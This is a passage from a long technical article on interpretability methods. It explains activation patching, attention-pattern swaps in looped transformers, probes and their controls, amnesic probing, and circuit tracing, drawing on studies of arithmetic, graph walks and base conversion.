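They also don't establish how the model adds. Yan could change single digits of the answer by editing the last position's vector in later layers, which shows that this vector controls the result. But Yan notes that these methods don't explain how earlier layers compute carries. A claim that the algorithm changed after layer 17 would need evidence about the quantities computed before and after that layer.

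The boundary is also less clear in other models. For sums of two numbers, Mamidanna and colleagues had to let the last position read in seven layers of Pythia-6.9B and eight of GPT-J-6B. Even then, the reduced models solved only 62% and 65% of the problems that the full models solved.

Changing how the problem was presented had an even larger effect. The reduced version of Llama-3-8B solved every problem phrased as "The sum of 42 and 20 is", but only 0.5% of those about people sharing cookies and 0.1% of those written as Python code. The full model solved nearly all of both. The full model might use a different algorithm to add in a story, or it might use the same one after its early layers have identified what to add. The reduced model would fail in either case, because the averages remove whatever those early layers have computed from the particular story.

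## What does copying attention patterns from one run into another show?

Copying an attention pattern from one run into another shows whether a difference in where a head attends is enough to change the model's answer. Blocking attention mostly makes a model worse, and many kinds of damage have similar effects. Copying may instead produce a specific different answer that researchers can predict in advance.

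### How activation patching works

Activation patching, which Yan used to copy the last position's vector between sums in Llama-3, works on any component of a model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in". This is the donor run.
2. Save the activation of one component, such as the output of an attention head.
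3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one. This is the receiving run.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component helps determine which city it names.

Researchers often pair a prompt that the model answers correctly with an altered one that it gets wrong. They can then patch in either direction. Restoring copies an activation from the correct run into the wrong one to see whether the right answer comes back, and corrupting does the reverse to see whether the right answer disappears.

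Restoring a head and corrupting it can give different results. If two heads supply the same fact, restoring either one may bring the answer back, but corrupting one may do nothing because the other still supplies the fact. If the answer depends on both heads, corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't repair it. Self-repair can also hide the effect of corrupting a head.

A common measure of success is the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Researchers often rescale it:

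$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{receiving}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{receiving}}}$$

Here *m* is the measure in each run. If it is 3 in the donor run, −1 in the receiving run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 0.75. Another measure is how often the patched run gives the answer a hypothesis predicts. This is easier to interpret, but it misses changes too small to alter the answer. The logit difference reflects those changes, but its recovery can be high even when the model gives neither of the two answers being compared.

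Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another, whereas ordinary patching changes what every later component receives. To test an induction head, for example, researchers could replace the previous-token head's output only where it feeds the induction head's keys. If the prediction changes, the induction head depends on that connection.

### Pattern, values or the whole output

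A head's output is its attention pattern α applied to its value vectors *V*, so researchers can copy the pattern, the values or both. Suppose each run has a list of people and their colours, and a head at the last position reads the colour of the person named in a question. The donor run's list is "Ann red, Bob blue", and its question is about Ann. The receiving run's list is "Ann green, Bob black", and its question is about Bob.

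| Copied from the donor run | Head output | Answer in the receiving run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\alpha_R V_R$ | black |
| Pattern only | $\alpha_D V_R$ | green |
| Values only | $\alpha_R V_D$ | blue |
| Whole output | $\alpha_D V_D$ | red |

The pattern patch makes the head read Ann's entry in the receiving run's list. Neither run outputs "green" without a patch, so the patch can't have copied that answer from the donor run. If "green" appears, the copied pattern determined where the head read, and the receiving run supplied the colour. With the values patch, the receiving run's pattern selects Bob's entry, and the donor run supplies the colour.

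If copying a head's attention pattern into another run doesn't change the model's output, the head may attend to the same positions in both runs, or later layers may not use what it reads. If copying the head's whole output changes the result but copying the pattern or the values alone does not, the pattern and the values probably depend on each other. For instance, the useful information in the donor run might be at a position that holds nothing useful in the receiving run. The prompts also have to line up token by token, because a copied weight on position 5 means little if position 5 has a different role in the other run.

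### A looped transformer that walks through graphs

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) used these patches on looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Every loop uses the same heads, so a head's attention can differ between loops only if its input vectors differ.

The main task was to walk through a graph of ten nodes, each with one arrow leading out and one leading in. The prompt listed the arrows, named a starting node and gave a number of steps. If the arrows run 0 → 1 → … → 9 → 0, eight steps from node 3 lead to node 1. The models had two layers with four heads each. Some looped through the two layers eight times and others six, and training scored only the answer after the last loop.

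Wu and colleagues applied each model's output layer after every loop to see how far the walk had progressed. From the second loop on, five of the twelve eight-loop models advanced one node per loop. Two others advanced two nodes per loop until they reached the target, then stayed there. The rest were less regular. One six-loop model, which had to fit eight steps into six loops, advanced two nodes in some loops and one in others.

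Wu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can differ between loops. But their readouts show the most common prediction over many examples, not the operation inside a loop.

To study the mechanism, they needed runs that differed only in the size of the step. They let a six-loop model finish an eight-step walk and then ran one extra loop. Before that loop, they applied a fitted map *J* to the vector at each position, keeping the model's own weights frozen:

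$$h_7 = F(J(h_6)), \qquad J(h) = h(D + AB) + b$$

Here $h_6$ stands for the vectors after six loops, *F* for the two shared layers, *D* for a diagonal matrix, *AB* for a matrix of rank 48 and *b* for a constant vector. One map was trained to make the extra loop move on one node, and another to make it move on two. Each map acts on every position separately, so only the frozen layers can look up an arrow elsewhere in the prompt.

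In the first model studied, the extra loop advanced one node in 48.2% of cases without a map and in 99.6% with the one-step map. With the two-step map, it reached the target node in 98.2% of cases. Accuracy fell when a map was reused. Applying the one-step map before each of two loops gave the right node in 93.6% of cases, but after eight such loops accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten nodes.

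### Swapping one-step and two-step patterns

In the first patching test, both runs used the one-step map, but on different graphs. The donor run's walk had reached node C, and its graph contained the arrow C → D. The receiving run's walk had reached node A, and its graph contained A → B and C → E. Without a patch, the donor run should answer D and the receiving run should answer B.

If the pattern determines which arrow the head reads, copying the pattern should make the receiving run answer E, which comes from that run's own graph, like "green" in the colour example. Copying the head's whole output should make the run answer D. Wu and colleagues patched one second-layer head at the position that produces the answer, using only pairs of runs that were both correct before patching. Averaged over three models, the pattern patch gave E in 77.8% of cases and the output patch gave D in 80.9%.

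They then compared runs with and without the one-step map on the same input, this time copying the patterns of all four second-layer heads at the answer position. Copying patterns from the run with the map into the run without it raised one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying them the other way lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. On the recovery scale, the first patch restored 0.37 of the map's effect and the second removed 0.52. The rest of the effect must have depended on something else, such as the value vectors or information already present at the answer position.

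In the most direct test, Wu and colleagues used the same input in two runs, with the one-step map in one and the two-step map in the other. They swapped the second-layer attention patterns between the runs in all heads and at all positions.

| Patterns copied | Answer counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the two-step run into the one-step run | Two steps on | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| From the one-step run into the two-step run | One step on | 0.5% | 78.5% |

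These are averages over three models. In the model studied first, the figures after patching were lower, at 45.4% and 60.9%.

### The same patches in a language model

Wu and colleagues repeated the first two tests on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. The prompt contained ten shuffled sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", with a question about who would have the letter after eight transfers. They had fine-tuned the model on one to four transfers and fitted a map on one to eight. The map therefore let the model follow a longer chain, rather than determining whether it took one step or two.

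They patched sixteen heads in the fourth loop, which they had selected on separate examples.

| Run | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Without the map | 0 |
| With the map | 251 |
| Without the map, patterns from the run with the map | 248 |
| With the map, patterns from the run without it | 0 |
| Without the map, values from the run with the map | 0 |
| Without the map, patterns from an unrelated graph | 0 |
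| Without the map, patterns from the wrong loop | 0 |
| Without the map, patterns copied in sixteen other heads | 0 |

In the controls, the patch worked only with the right heads, the right loop and patterns from the right graph, so an arbitrary disturbance of these heads is unlikely to produce the right answer.

In the test with two different graphs, the pattern patch also gave the predicted answer in 71.1% of cases, and the output patch did so in 93.8%. Patterns from the wrong loop disrupted many answers but never produced the predicted one. Copying only the values left the original answer unchanged in 221 of 256 cases. This doesn't show that the values are unimportant, because the two sets of sentences differed in only three of their ten transfers, so the transfer that led to the receiving run's answer was usually the same in both.

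Wu and colleagues also tested whether restoring the selected heads' original outputs would repair broken answers. They first gave the heads queries from a run with a different starting point, which broke many answers, and then put the original outputs back. This repaired 74.0% of the broken graph answers and all 249 of the broken Ouro answers. Putting back the outputs of comparison heads repaired 0.5% of the graph answers and none of the Ouro answers.

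### Did the looped model change its algorithm?

The experiments are good evidence that an attention pattern can determine which of two moves a model makes, but weaker evidence that the models change their algorithm in ordinary runs.

Wu and colleagues chose the three graph models because their readouts sometimes advanced one node and sometimes two, so the averages might not hold for other models. Training also affects which moves an attention map can produce. In another experiment, they trained five pairs of eight-loop models from the same starting weights. One model in each pair learned only from the final answer, and the other also learned from the correct node after each loop.

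| Training | One-step accuracy with a map | Two-step accuracy with a map |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Correct node after every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a map selects computations the model has already learned and doesn't create new ones. That seems reasonable for the one-step map, since the second group of models made that move in every loop during training. But the result doesn't show that any of the models would use the same computation without being given a map.

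The switch between one step and two came from the fitted maps, in a loop beyond the six used in training. A more direct test of an attention shift would be to find a model that naturally advances two nodes in one loop and one in the next, and swap the attention patterns between those loops. If the step size followed the pattern, attention would explain the model's own change in step size.

Even then, the two moves might belong to one algorithm with different settings. In the swap experiment, the one-step run usually gave the two-step answer while keeping its own second-layer value vectors. The second layer therefore seems to do much the same thing in both runs, reading an entry and passing on its contents, with only the choice of entry differing. The algorithm hasn't changed at that level of description, but it may differ in finer detail, since one run might compute an intermediate node that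 the other doesn't need. We can't tell from the attention patterns, because they don't show which quantities the first layer computed.

### A choice of solver in the residual stream

A choice between different ways of fitting data would be a larger change than a choice between one step and two. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, looked for such a choice in transformers with 44 to 612 million parameters. Each prompt gave 32 examples of inputs and results, followed by a new input whose result the model had to predict. The data favoured one of four methods:

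- **Ridge regression** keeps all the coefficients of a linear formula small.
- **Lasso** sets many of those coefficients to zero.
- **Huber regression** limits the influence of outliers.
- **Nearest neighbours** bases its prediction on the most similar examples.

This claim is about inputs, not layers. Zhang and Ma labelled each of the model's answers with the method that gave the closest answer. They also found that a probe could decode the most suitable method from the middle layers.

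Next, they copied the part of the residual stream that carried this information from a prompt suited to one method into a prompt suited to another. In the 306-million-parameter model, the answer became closest to the donor prompt's method in 73.8% of cases, compared with 13.2%, 18.7% and 24.5% for three control patches.

In the 167-million-parameter model, patching the residual stream at layer 9 changed the closest method in 69.1% of cases, compared with 55.1% for the feed-forward output at layer 8 and 42.5% for the attention output at layer 8. This doesn't contradict the looped-transformer results. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have written, so it should carry more information than a single block's output. Zhang and Ma also patched attention outputs rather than attention patterns. In the looped models, too, the map first put the choice in the residual stream,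 and attention then carried it out.

The patch may not have replaced one method with another. Across the benchmark's six kinds of data, using the alternative method instead of the suitable one raises the error by about 0.13 on average, but the patch raised it by only 0.012. Many answers may therefore have moved just past the midpoint between the two methods' answers. Zhang and Ma also found that the model's preference changed gradually as the data changed, which could reflect one adjustable procedure. They treat the closest method as a proxy and don't claim to have found a discrete switch or shown that ordinary language models work this way.

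### Why a head attends where it does

Copying an attention pattern from one run into another can show that the pattern matters, but it doesn't explain how the pattern arose. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced query-key attribution to explain this. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs traced how features inside a model influence one another, but they treated attention patterns as fixed.

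When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, it predicts "Sally". The earlier graph showed that this prediction came from the first "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Query-key attribution splits a head's score for a position into parts. Kamath and colleagues first describe each vector in the residual stream as a sum of features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few recognisable parts. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

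$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{a,b} x_a\, y_b\, f_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_b$$

Here $x_a$ is the strength of feature $f_a$ at the position that reads, $y_b$ is the strength of feature $f_b$ at the position it may read from, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce queries and keys. The full sum also includes constant terms and whatever the features don't capture.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads, about 3 to 10% of all heads, combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from these heads' keys. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names instead.

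In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, the second "Aunt Mary" led to "Sue" through at least two separate matches. One linked "Mary" to the token that had followed it earlier, and the other linked features for the names of aunts and uncles. An attention map shows one weight for "Sue", so it can't separate the two matches.

In another example, one set of heads linked "yellow" to "banana" when the question was whether a banana is yellow, and another set linked "red" to "banana" when the question was about red. Matching features raised the attention scores in the first set and lowered them in the second, while mismatched features did the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries moved the heads' attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This may be one comparison with separate heads for its two outcomes, though it could look like two procedures from the attention maps alone.

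The method explains attention scores but not the final weights, because a position can gain weight when another position's score falls. Researchers still have to find those cases by inspection. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which adjust queries and keys according to position and so can affect a score through information that isn't in the residual stream.

### When a patch activates a dormant pathway

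Copying only some directions of an activation carries an additional risk. Makelov and colleagues show that such a subspace patch can change the output through a pathway that neither run normally uses. For a single direction *v* of length one, the patch is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_R + (v \cdot h_D - v \cdot h_R)\,v$$

where $h_D$ and $h_R$ are the activations in the donor and receiving runs.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the runs, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 in both runs, but changing it can change the answer. If the donor activation is (1, 0) and the receiving one is (−1, 0), copying the whole activation doesn't change the answer. Patching along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither run, so the answer may change. A researcher could wrongly conclude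 that the model normally uses the diagonal direction to carry the information.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in the task where a model must choose between "Mary" and "John". One direction in a feed-forward block seemed to encode the names' positions, although Wang and colleagues had found that the block contributed almost nothing. Feed-forward blocks are prone to this problem because their hidden activations can vary in many directions without changing the block's output.

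Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream, where Zhang and Ma applied their main patch, is less prone to this problem. Patching the whole component as well is a useful check. If that has no effect but patching a single direction does, the single-direction patch may have activated a dormant pathway.

The patches in looped transformers replaced whole attention patterns, so they avoid this problem at the patched heads. But the donor patterns came from runs altered by a map trained to produce a chosen answer. Makelov and colleagues warn about directions found by similar optimisation, and this map too could have used a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

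### When freezing attention changes the result

Researchers sometimes hold attention patterns fixed while they change something else. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, show how much this can matter. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that writes out its reasoning, add two three-digit numbers. At one step, they changed a digit in the reasoning, so that "511 + 30 =" became "611 + 30 =", for example. They checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the changed number, or with 541.

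| Attention patterns | Answers that followed the changed number |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the change | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from other problems with unchanged reasoning | 73.3% |
| Frozen, from other problems with changed reasoning | 14.7% |

When attention was free to change, the model seemed to make little use of the number it had just written. When its attention patterns were frozen to those from ordinary runs, it used that number most of the time. Freezing alone doesn't explain the difference, because frozen patterns from altered runs had the opposite effect. Kang and colleagues conclude that changing the digit shifted the model's attention, which altered the mechanism they were trying to measure.

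The effect also depended on which layers they patched. When they patched the changed number into layers 5 to 19, the model mostly followed it, but patching earlier or later layers mostly left the original answer in place. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and that attention then moves away from the changed number.

The free run better shows how the model handles an error in its reasoning. The frozen run may better show how the model uses its own correct numbers, although it combines attention patterns and text that would not normally occur together. An attention shift that appears after an intervention may also be a response to the intervention, so it might not occur in an ordinary run.

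Freezing attention patterns can also help isolate the heads under study by limiting self-repair. When Kamath and colleagues froze the patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads had compensated by attending to positions they normally don't.

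## If an intermediate result can be decoded from a layer, does the model use it?

A probe can decode an intermediate result from a layer even when nothing later in the network depends on it, so successful decoding doesn't show that the model uses the result. An algorithm consists partly of its intermediate quantities, and researchers usually look for them with probes. But if one quantity is easiest to decode in layer 2 and another in layer 9, that doesn't establish that the model computes them in that order.

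### How a linear probe works

To fit a probe, researchers run a trained model on many inputs, save the vector *h* at a chosen position and layer, and look for a linear formula that predicts a known quantity from it. For categories, such as noun and verb, the formula is

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where fitting adjusts only *W* and *b*, so the model itself stays the same. For numbers, the probe is an ordinary linear regression. Testing a probe at every layer on new inputs gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

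*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied linear probes to ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. Probes for the image's class were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later layers receive only what earlier layers pass on, so they can't have gained information about the image. The rise in accuracy shows that the information became easier for a linear formula to extract. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone recognize the danger.

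In a transformer, this argument applies to all positions taken together. At a single position, the probe's accuracy can also rise because attention has brought in information from other positions, and the accuracy curve doesn't distinguish the two causes.

### Checking that the probe measures the model

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, using the model's vectors only to recognise the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their part-of-speech example, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags. The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model.

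| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. The first layer may have scored better on accuracy only because each word's identity is easier to recover from it.

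However, accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the vectors came from a random model. In the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to use random labels when probing for properties of whole sentences.

Another control is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Therefore, not everything a probe finds is a result of training.

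Researchers can also try to predict the quantity directly from the raw inputs. Nesting depth in a string of brackets, for example, is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. Any network that counts brackets will make depth easy to decode, whether or not it uses depth.

A quantity can pass these controls and still be irrelevant to the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present in one such network's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors both networks started with. With random initial word vectors,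 accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Removing the decoded information

If a model uses a quantity, removing that quantity should make the model worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by fitting a probe, deleting the directions it used, and fitting a new probe to what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered vectors.

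They applied the method to the vectors from which BERT predicts words. Before any removal, BERT's word predictions were about 94% accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe decoded both part of speech and phrase boundaries well, but only removing part of speech did much harm to BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. So if removing a property has little effect, this is evidence only about the computation after the point of removal.

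Removal can also destroy more than its target. To remove grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage might have been unrelated to grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares this method, which deletes directions repeatedly, with two more precise ones. In two of the paper's three cases, random deletion did more harm than repeated deletion. This did not happen with the more precise methods.

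Deleting too little causes the opposite problem. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examined the common practice of deleting only the direction that a probe found. Suppose a vector stores the same quantity twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can recover *y* perfectly. The model fails if later layers use the first copy and behaves as before if they use the second, but neither result shows what the model would do without *y*.

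In small trained networks, Jiang found that a probe could still decode information after deletions that reduced the model's accuracy. In a transformer that tracked bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still decode depth perfectly. On a second task, tracking whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting about 96 of the transformer's 128 directions removed 94.5% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 0.1% for the same number of random directions. After the larger loss, a new probe was still right 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the information survived.

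The layer where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the layer where the model is most sensitive to deleting the probe's direction. In a version of the language model Pythia-160M fine-tuned to track brackets, probe accuracy peaked at 98.8% in layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's performance most in layer 7, by 30.2 percentage points.

Models do seem to use some decoded quantities. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes removing the decoded sum of two numbers from a middle layer, and concludes that the model relied on it. Deleting random directions instead left accuracy at 100%.

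*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied two-layer models that had to choose the right closing bracket. Probes could decode nesting depth and the distance between brackets, but here, by contrast, deleting the directions for either barely changed accuracy on distant pairs. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its match lowered that accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one. But changing the queries and keys suggested that depth and distance helped determine where the head attended, so the models may have used these quantities in a way that deleting a few directions didn't reveal.

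### Extracting a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared probes with causal tests on a task whose formula suggests specific intermediate results. A transformer receives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and must return that digit of *N* written in base *B*. Positions count from the right, starting at 0. The formula is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

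where the half-brackets mean "drop the fraction" and "mod *B*" means the remainder after dividing by *B*. This suggests an algorithm with four stages, which work as follows for *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1:

1. Raise the base to the power of the position: $16^1 = 16$.
2. Divide the number by the result: $255/16 = 15.94$.
3. Drop the fraction, which leaves 15.
4. Take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is again 15.

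The answer is 15, usually written F in base 16. As a check, 15 × 16 + 15 = 255. The model writes every answer as two decimal digits, so it should produce "15" here and "00" for *D* = 2, where 255 has no digit.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks, each from a different random starting point, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that weren't in the training data.

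In the tests, the prompt gave *N*, then *B*, then *D*, followed by a marker for the start of the answer. Each digit was a separate token. The "D position" is the position of the digit after the letter D. The model produces the first digit of its answer at the marker and the second digit at the position of the first. These two positions are the "output positions".

This order limits where a staged calculation could happen. The positions for *N* and *B* come too early to read *D*, so they can't hold $B^D$ or $N/B^D$. If the model computes either value before the output positions, it must do so at the *D* position. Only the output positions come after *D*, so only they can use what the *D* position holds.

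### What the probes found

Darade and Thorat used $R^2$ to measure how well a probe predicted each quantity. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average. They number the layers from 0.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | $R^2$ from the trained model | $R^2$ from raw *N*, *B* and *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | D position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
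| $N/B^D$ | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor$ | D position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

These results look like the staged algorithm spread over the layers, with the power first, the quotients next and the answer last. Someone with only the probes might conclude that the model switches from one operation to another as depth increases.

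Much of the pattern was there before training, though. Darade and Thorat fitted the same probes to networks with random weights, then measured how much training closed the gap between those networks' scores and a perfect score. If $R^2$ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, training has closed half the gap. Training closed 98.0% of the gap for $B^D$ at the D position in layer 0, and 89.1% for the answer at the second output position in layer 9. For the quotients at the D position, it closed at most 32.8%, in layer 6, so the untrained networks must have come close to the trained score of 0.96 in layer 2.

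The comparison with raw inputs is weaker evidence than it looks, because that regression had only three input numbers and the probe had 384. The probe data also covered at most ten bases, so $B^D$ took only a few dozen values. The probe could have learned a separate value for each pair of *B* and *D*, even if the vector didn't encode $B^D$. Training a probe to predict a random label for each pair would show how easily it can do this.

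### Which layers the output positions need

Next, Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions' attention to the D position in chosen layers, leaving all other attention in place.

| Layers blocked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0 and 1 | 73.08% |
| 0 to 2 | 55.85% |
| 4 to 9 | 99.75% |
| 2 to 9 | 91.04% |
| 1 to 9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

Blocking layers 4 to 9 made almost no difference. Blocking layers 2 and 3 as well lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, and adding layer 1 to the blocked layers lowered it by another 56. The model therefore depends most on what the output positions read in layer 1, when the D position has been through only layer 0. Later layers can partly compensate, since the model still got 73.08% right with layers 0 and 1 blocked.

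This doesn't match the probe results well. If the output positions relied on the quotients, we might expect them to read the quotients from layer 2 onwards, when the quotients were easiest to decode. But a probe could already decode the quotients quite well after layer 0, so the output positions might have been reading them in layer 1. Blocking alone can't show whether the output positions used the quotients.

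### What the route carries

Darade and Thorat tested this with patching. They replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from the D position with those from a donor run. The donor's prompt differed from the original in only one of *N*, *B* and *D*, and had a different answer.

Suppose the receiving run has *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, so its own answer is 15. The table gives a possible donor of each kind, with the measured results for patches in every layer.

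| What differs | Example donor (*N*, *B*, *D*) | Donor's $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor$ | Kept its own answer | Gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100, 16, 1 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 255, 10, 1 | 25 | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 255, 16, 2 | 0 | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions took the quotient from the D position, the donor with *N* = 100 would change the answer by supplying 6 instead of 15. The donor with *B* = 10 would supply 25, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 16, so the answer would also change. This donor would also supply a different value of $B^D$. But donors that differed only in *N* or *B* never changed the answer. This route seems to carry information to the output positions about which digit to return, but nothing that depends on *N* or *B*.

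With the prompt in this order, the output positions can get *D* only from the D position, so a patch in every layer had to supply the donor's *D*. This makes the 99.84% less surprising. The evidence against the staged account comes from the two rows without any change.

Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases and left the original answer in 25.11%. The effect ranged from 42.72% to 81.13% across the three networks. Layer 1 therefore has a large influence, but the other layers that read *D* contribute too.

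### Where the three inputs meet

The model could still combine *N* and *B* before it reads *D*. For example, the positions for *B* could read *N* and compute all the digits of *N* in base *B*, and the output positions could then pick the digit that *D* specifies. This would be a different algorithm from the staged one, and patching the *D* position wouldn't detect it.

Darade and Thorat therefore searched for a small set of attention routes that could do most of the task. They started at the output positions and blocked one incoming route at a time, first in layer 0 and then in more and more layers. If blocking a route lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points, they kept it and repeated the search at the positions it came from. Finally, they blocked every candidate route they hadn't kept.

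The networks still got 93.40% of answers right with only 28.33% of the possible routes between positions, each kept in only some layers. The digits of *N* fed directly into both output positions. The digits of *B* were first combined at the last digit of *B*, which fed into both output positions, and *D* had its own route to them. Another route ran from the first output position to the second. The three networks shared 17 of the 18 routes found in any of them.

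No route carried the digits of *N* to the positions for *B*. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with stricter and looser thresholds and found only one link between the two inputs, from the letter N to the letter B, in one network at the loosest threshold. The model therefore seems to combine *N*, *B* and *D* mainly at the output positions.

A different set of routes might do the task as well as the one the search found. Removing one route at a time can also miss two routes that can each compensate for the loss of the other. The reduced networks were about six percentage points less accurate than the full networks, so the full networks must use something that the search left out.

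### What remains open

Together, the tests make it unlikely that the model computes a power and a quotient at the D position and passes them on. The quotients may appear there because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Darade and Thorat suggest that calculations useful at the output positions could produce related quantities at the D position as a side effect. Some of these quantities are also easy to decode from untrained networks, which have learned no calculation.

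The model might still use the staged algorithm at the output positions. *N*, *B* and *D* reach those positions by separate routes, and the network could then compute the power, the quotient and the remainder in turn. Darade and Thorat did not analyze this part of the computation, and they don't claim that the model never uses the formula. The answer is easiest to decode in the last layer, which is consistent with the staged algorithm and with many others.

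The main results come from only three networks, all with the same design. One five-layer network gave similar results. Donors that differed in *N* or *B* changed nothing, while donors that differed in *D* transferred their answer in 99.87% of cases. The tests also used only one of the six prompt orders included in training. When *D* comes first, the model can combine it with *N* and *B* at later prompt positions, and might then calculate the quotient before the output positions.

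## When have attention patterns pointed to the right algorithm?

Attention patterns have pointed to a well-supported algorithm in a few small, controlled studies. The best of these is *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), which derived predictions from four candidate algorithms and compared its models with them. Most of its evidence came from patching and probing, and the attention maps were consistent with that evidence.

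### Tracking a shuffled row of objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row and someone rearranges them repeatedly. The model reads a list of rearrangements, called permutations, and must give the current order after each one. Li and colleagues write a permutation as a list of destinations, so 42315 moves the object in first place to fourth place and leaves the one in second place where it is. Applying 42315 and then 12534 turns ABCDE into DBAEC.

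A model can combine any neighbouring permutations first and join the results later, as with addition. Unlike numbers in a sum, permutations have to stay in order, because swapping two of them can give a different row.

Every permutation is also either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps of two objects to produce it. The final order is odd if the list contains an odd number of odd permutations. This property, called parity, doesn't depend on the order of the list, so it is much easier to compute than the final order. Knowing the parity also halves the number of possible answers, from six to three with three objects and from 120 to 60 with five.

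### What four algorithms predict

Li and colleagues considered four ways in which a transformer might do this:

- The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer, passing the current order from each position to the next.
- The parallel algorithm finds the order at every position within a fixed number of layers, however long the list. For three objects, it can do this by tracking parity and counting three-way rotations. For five, the number of layers is thought to have to grow with the list.
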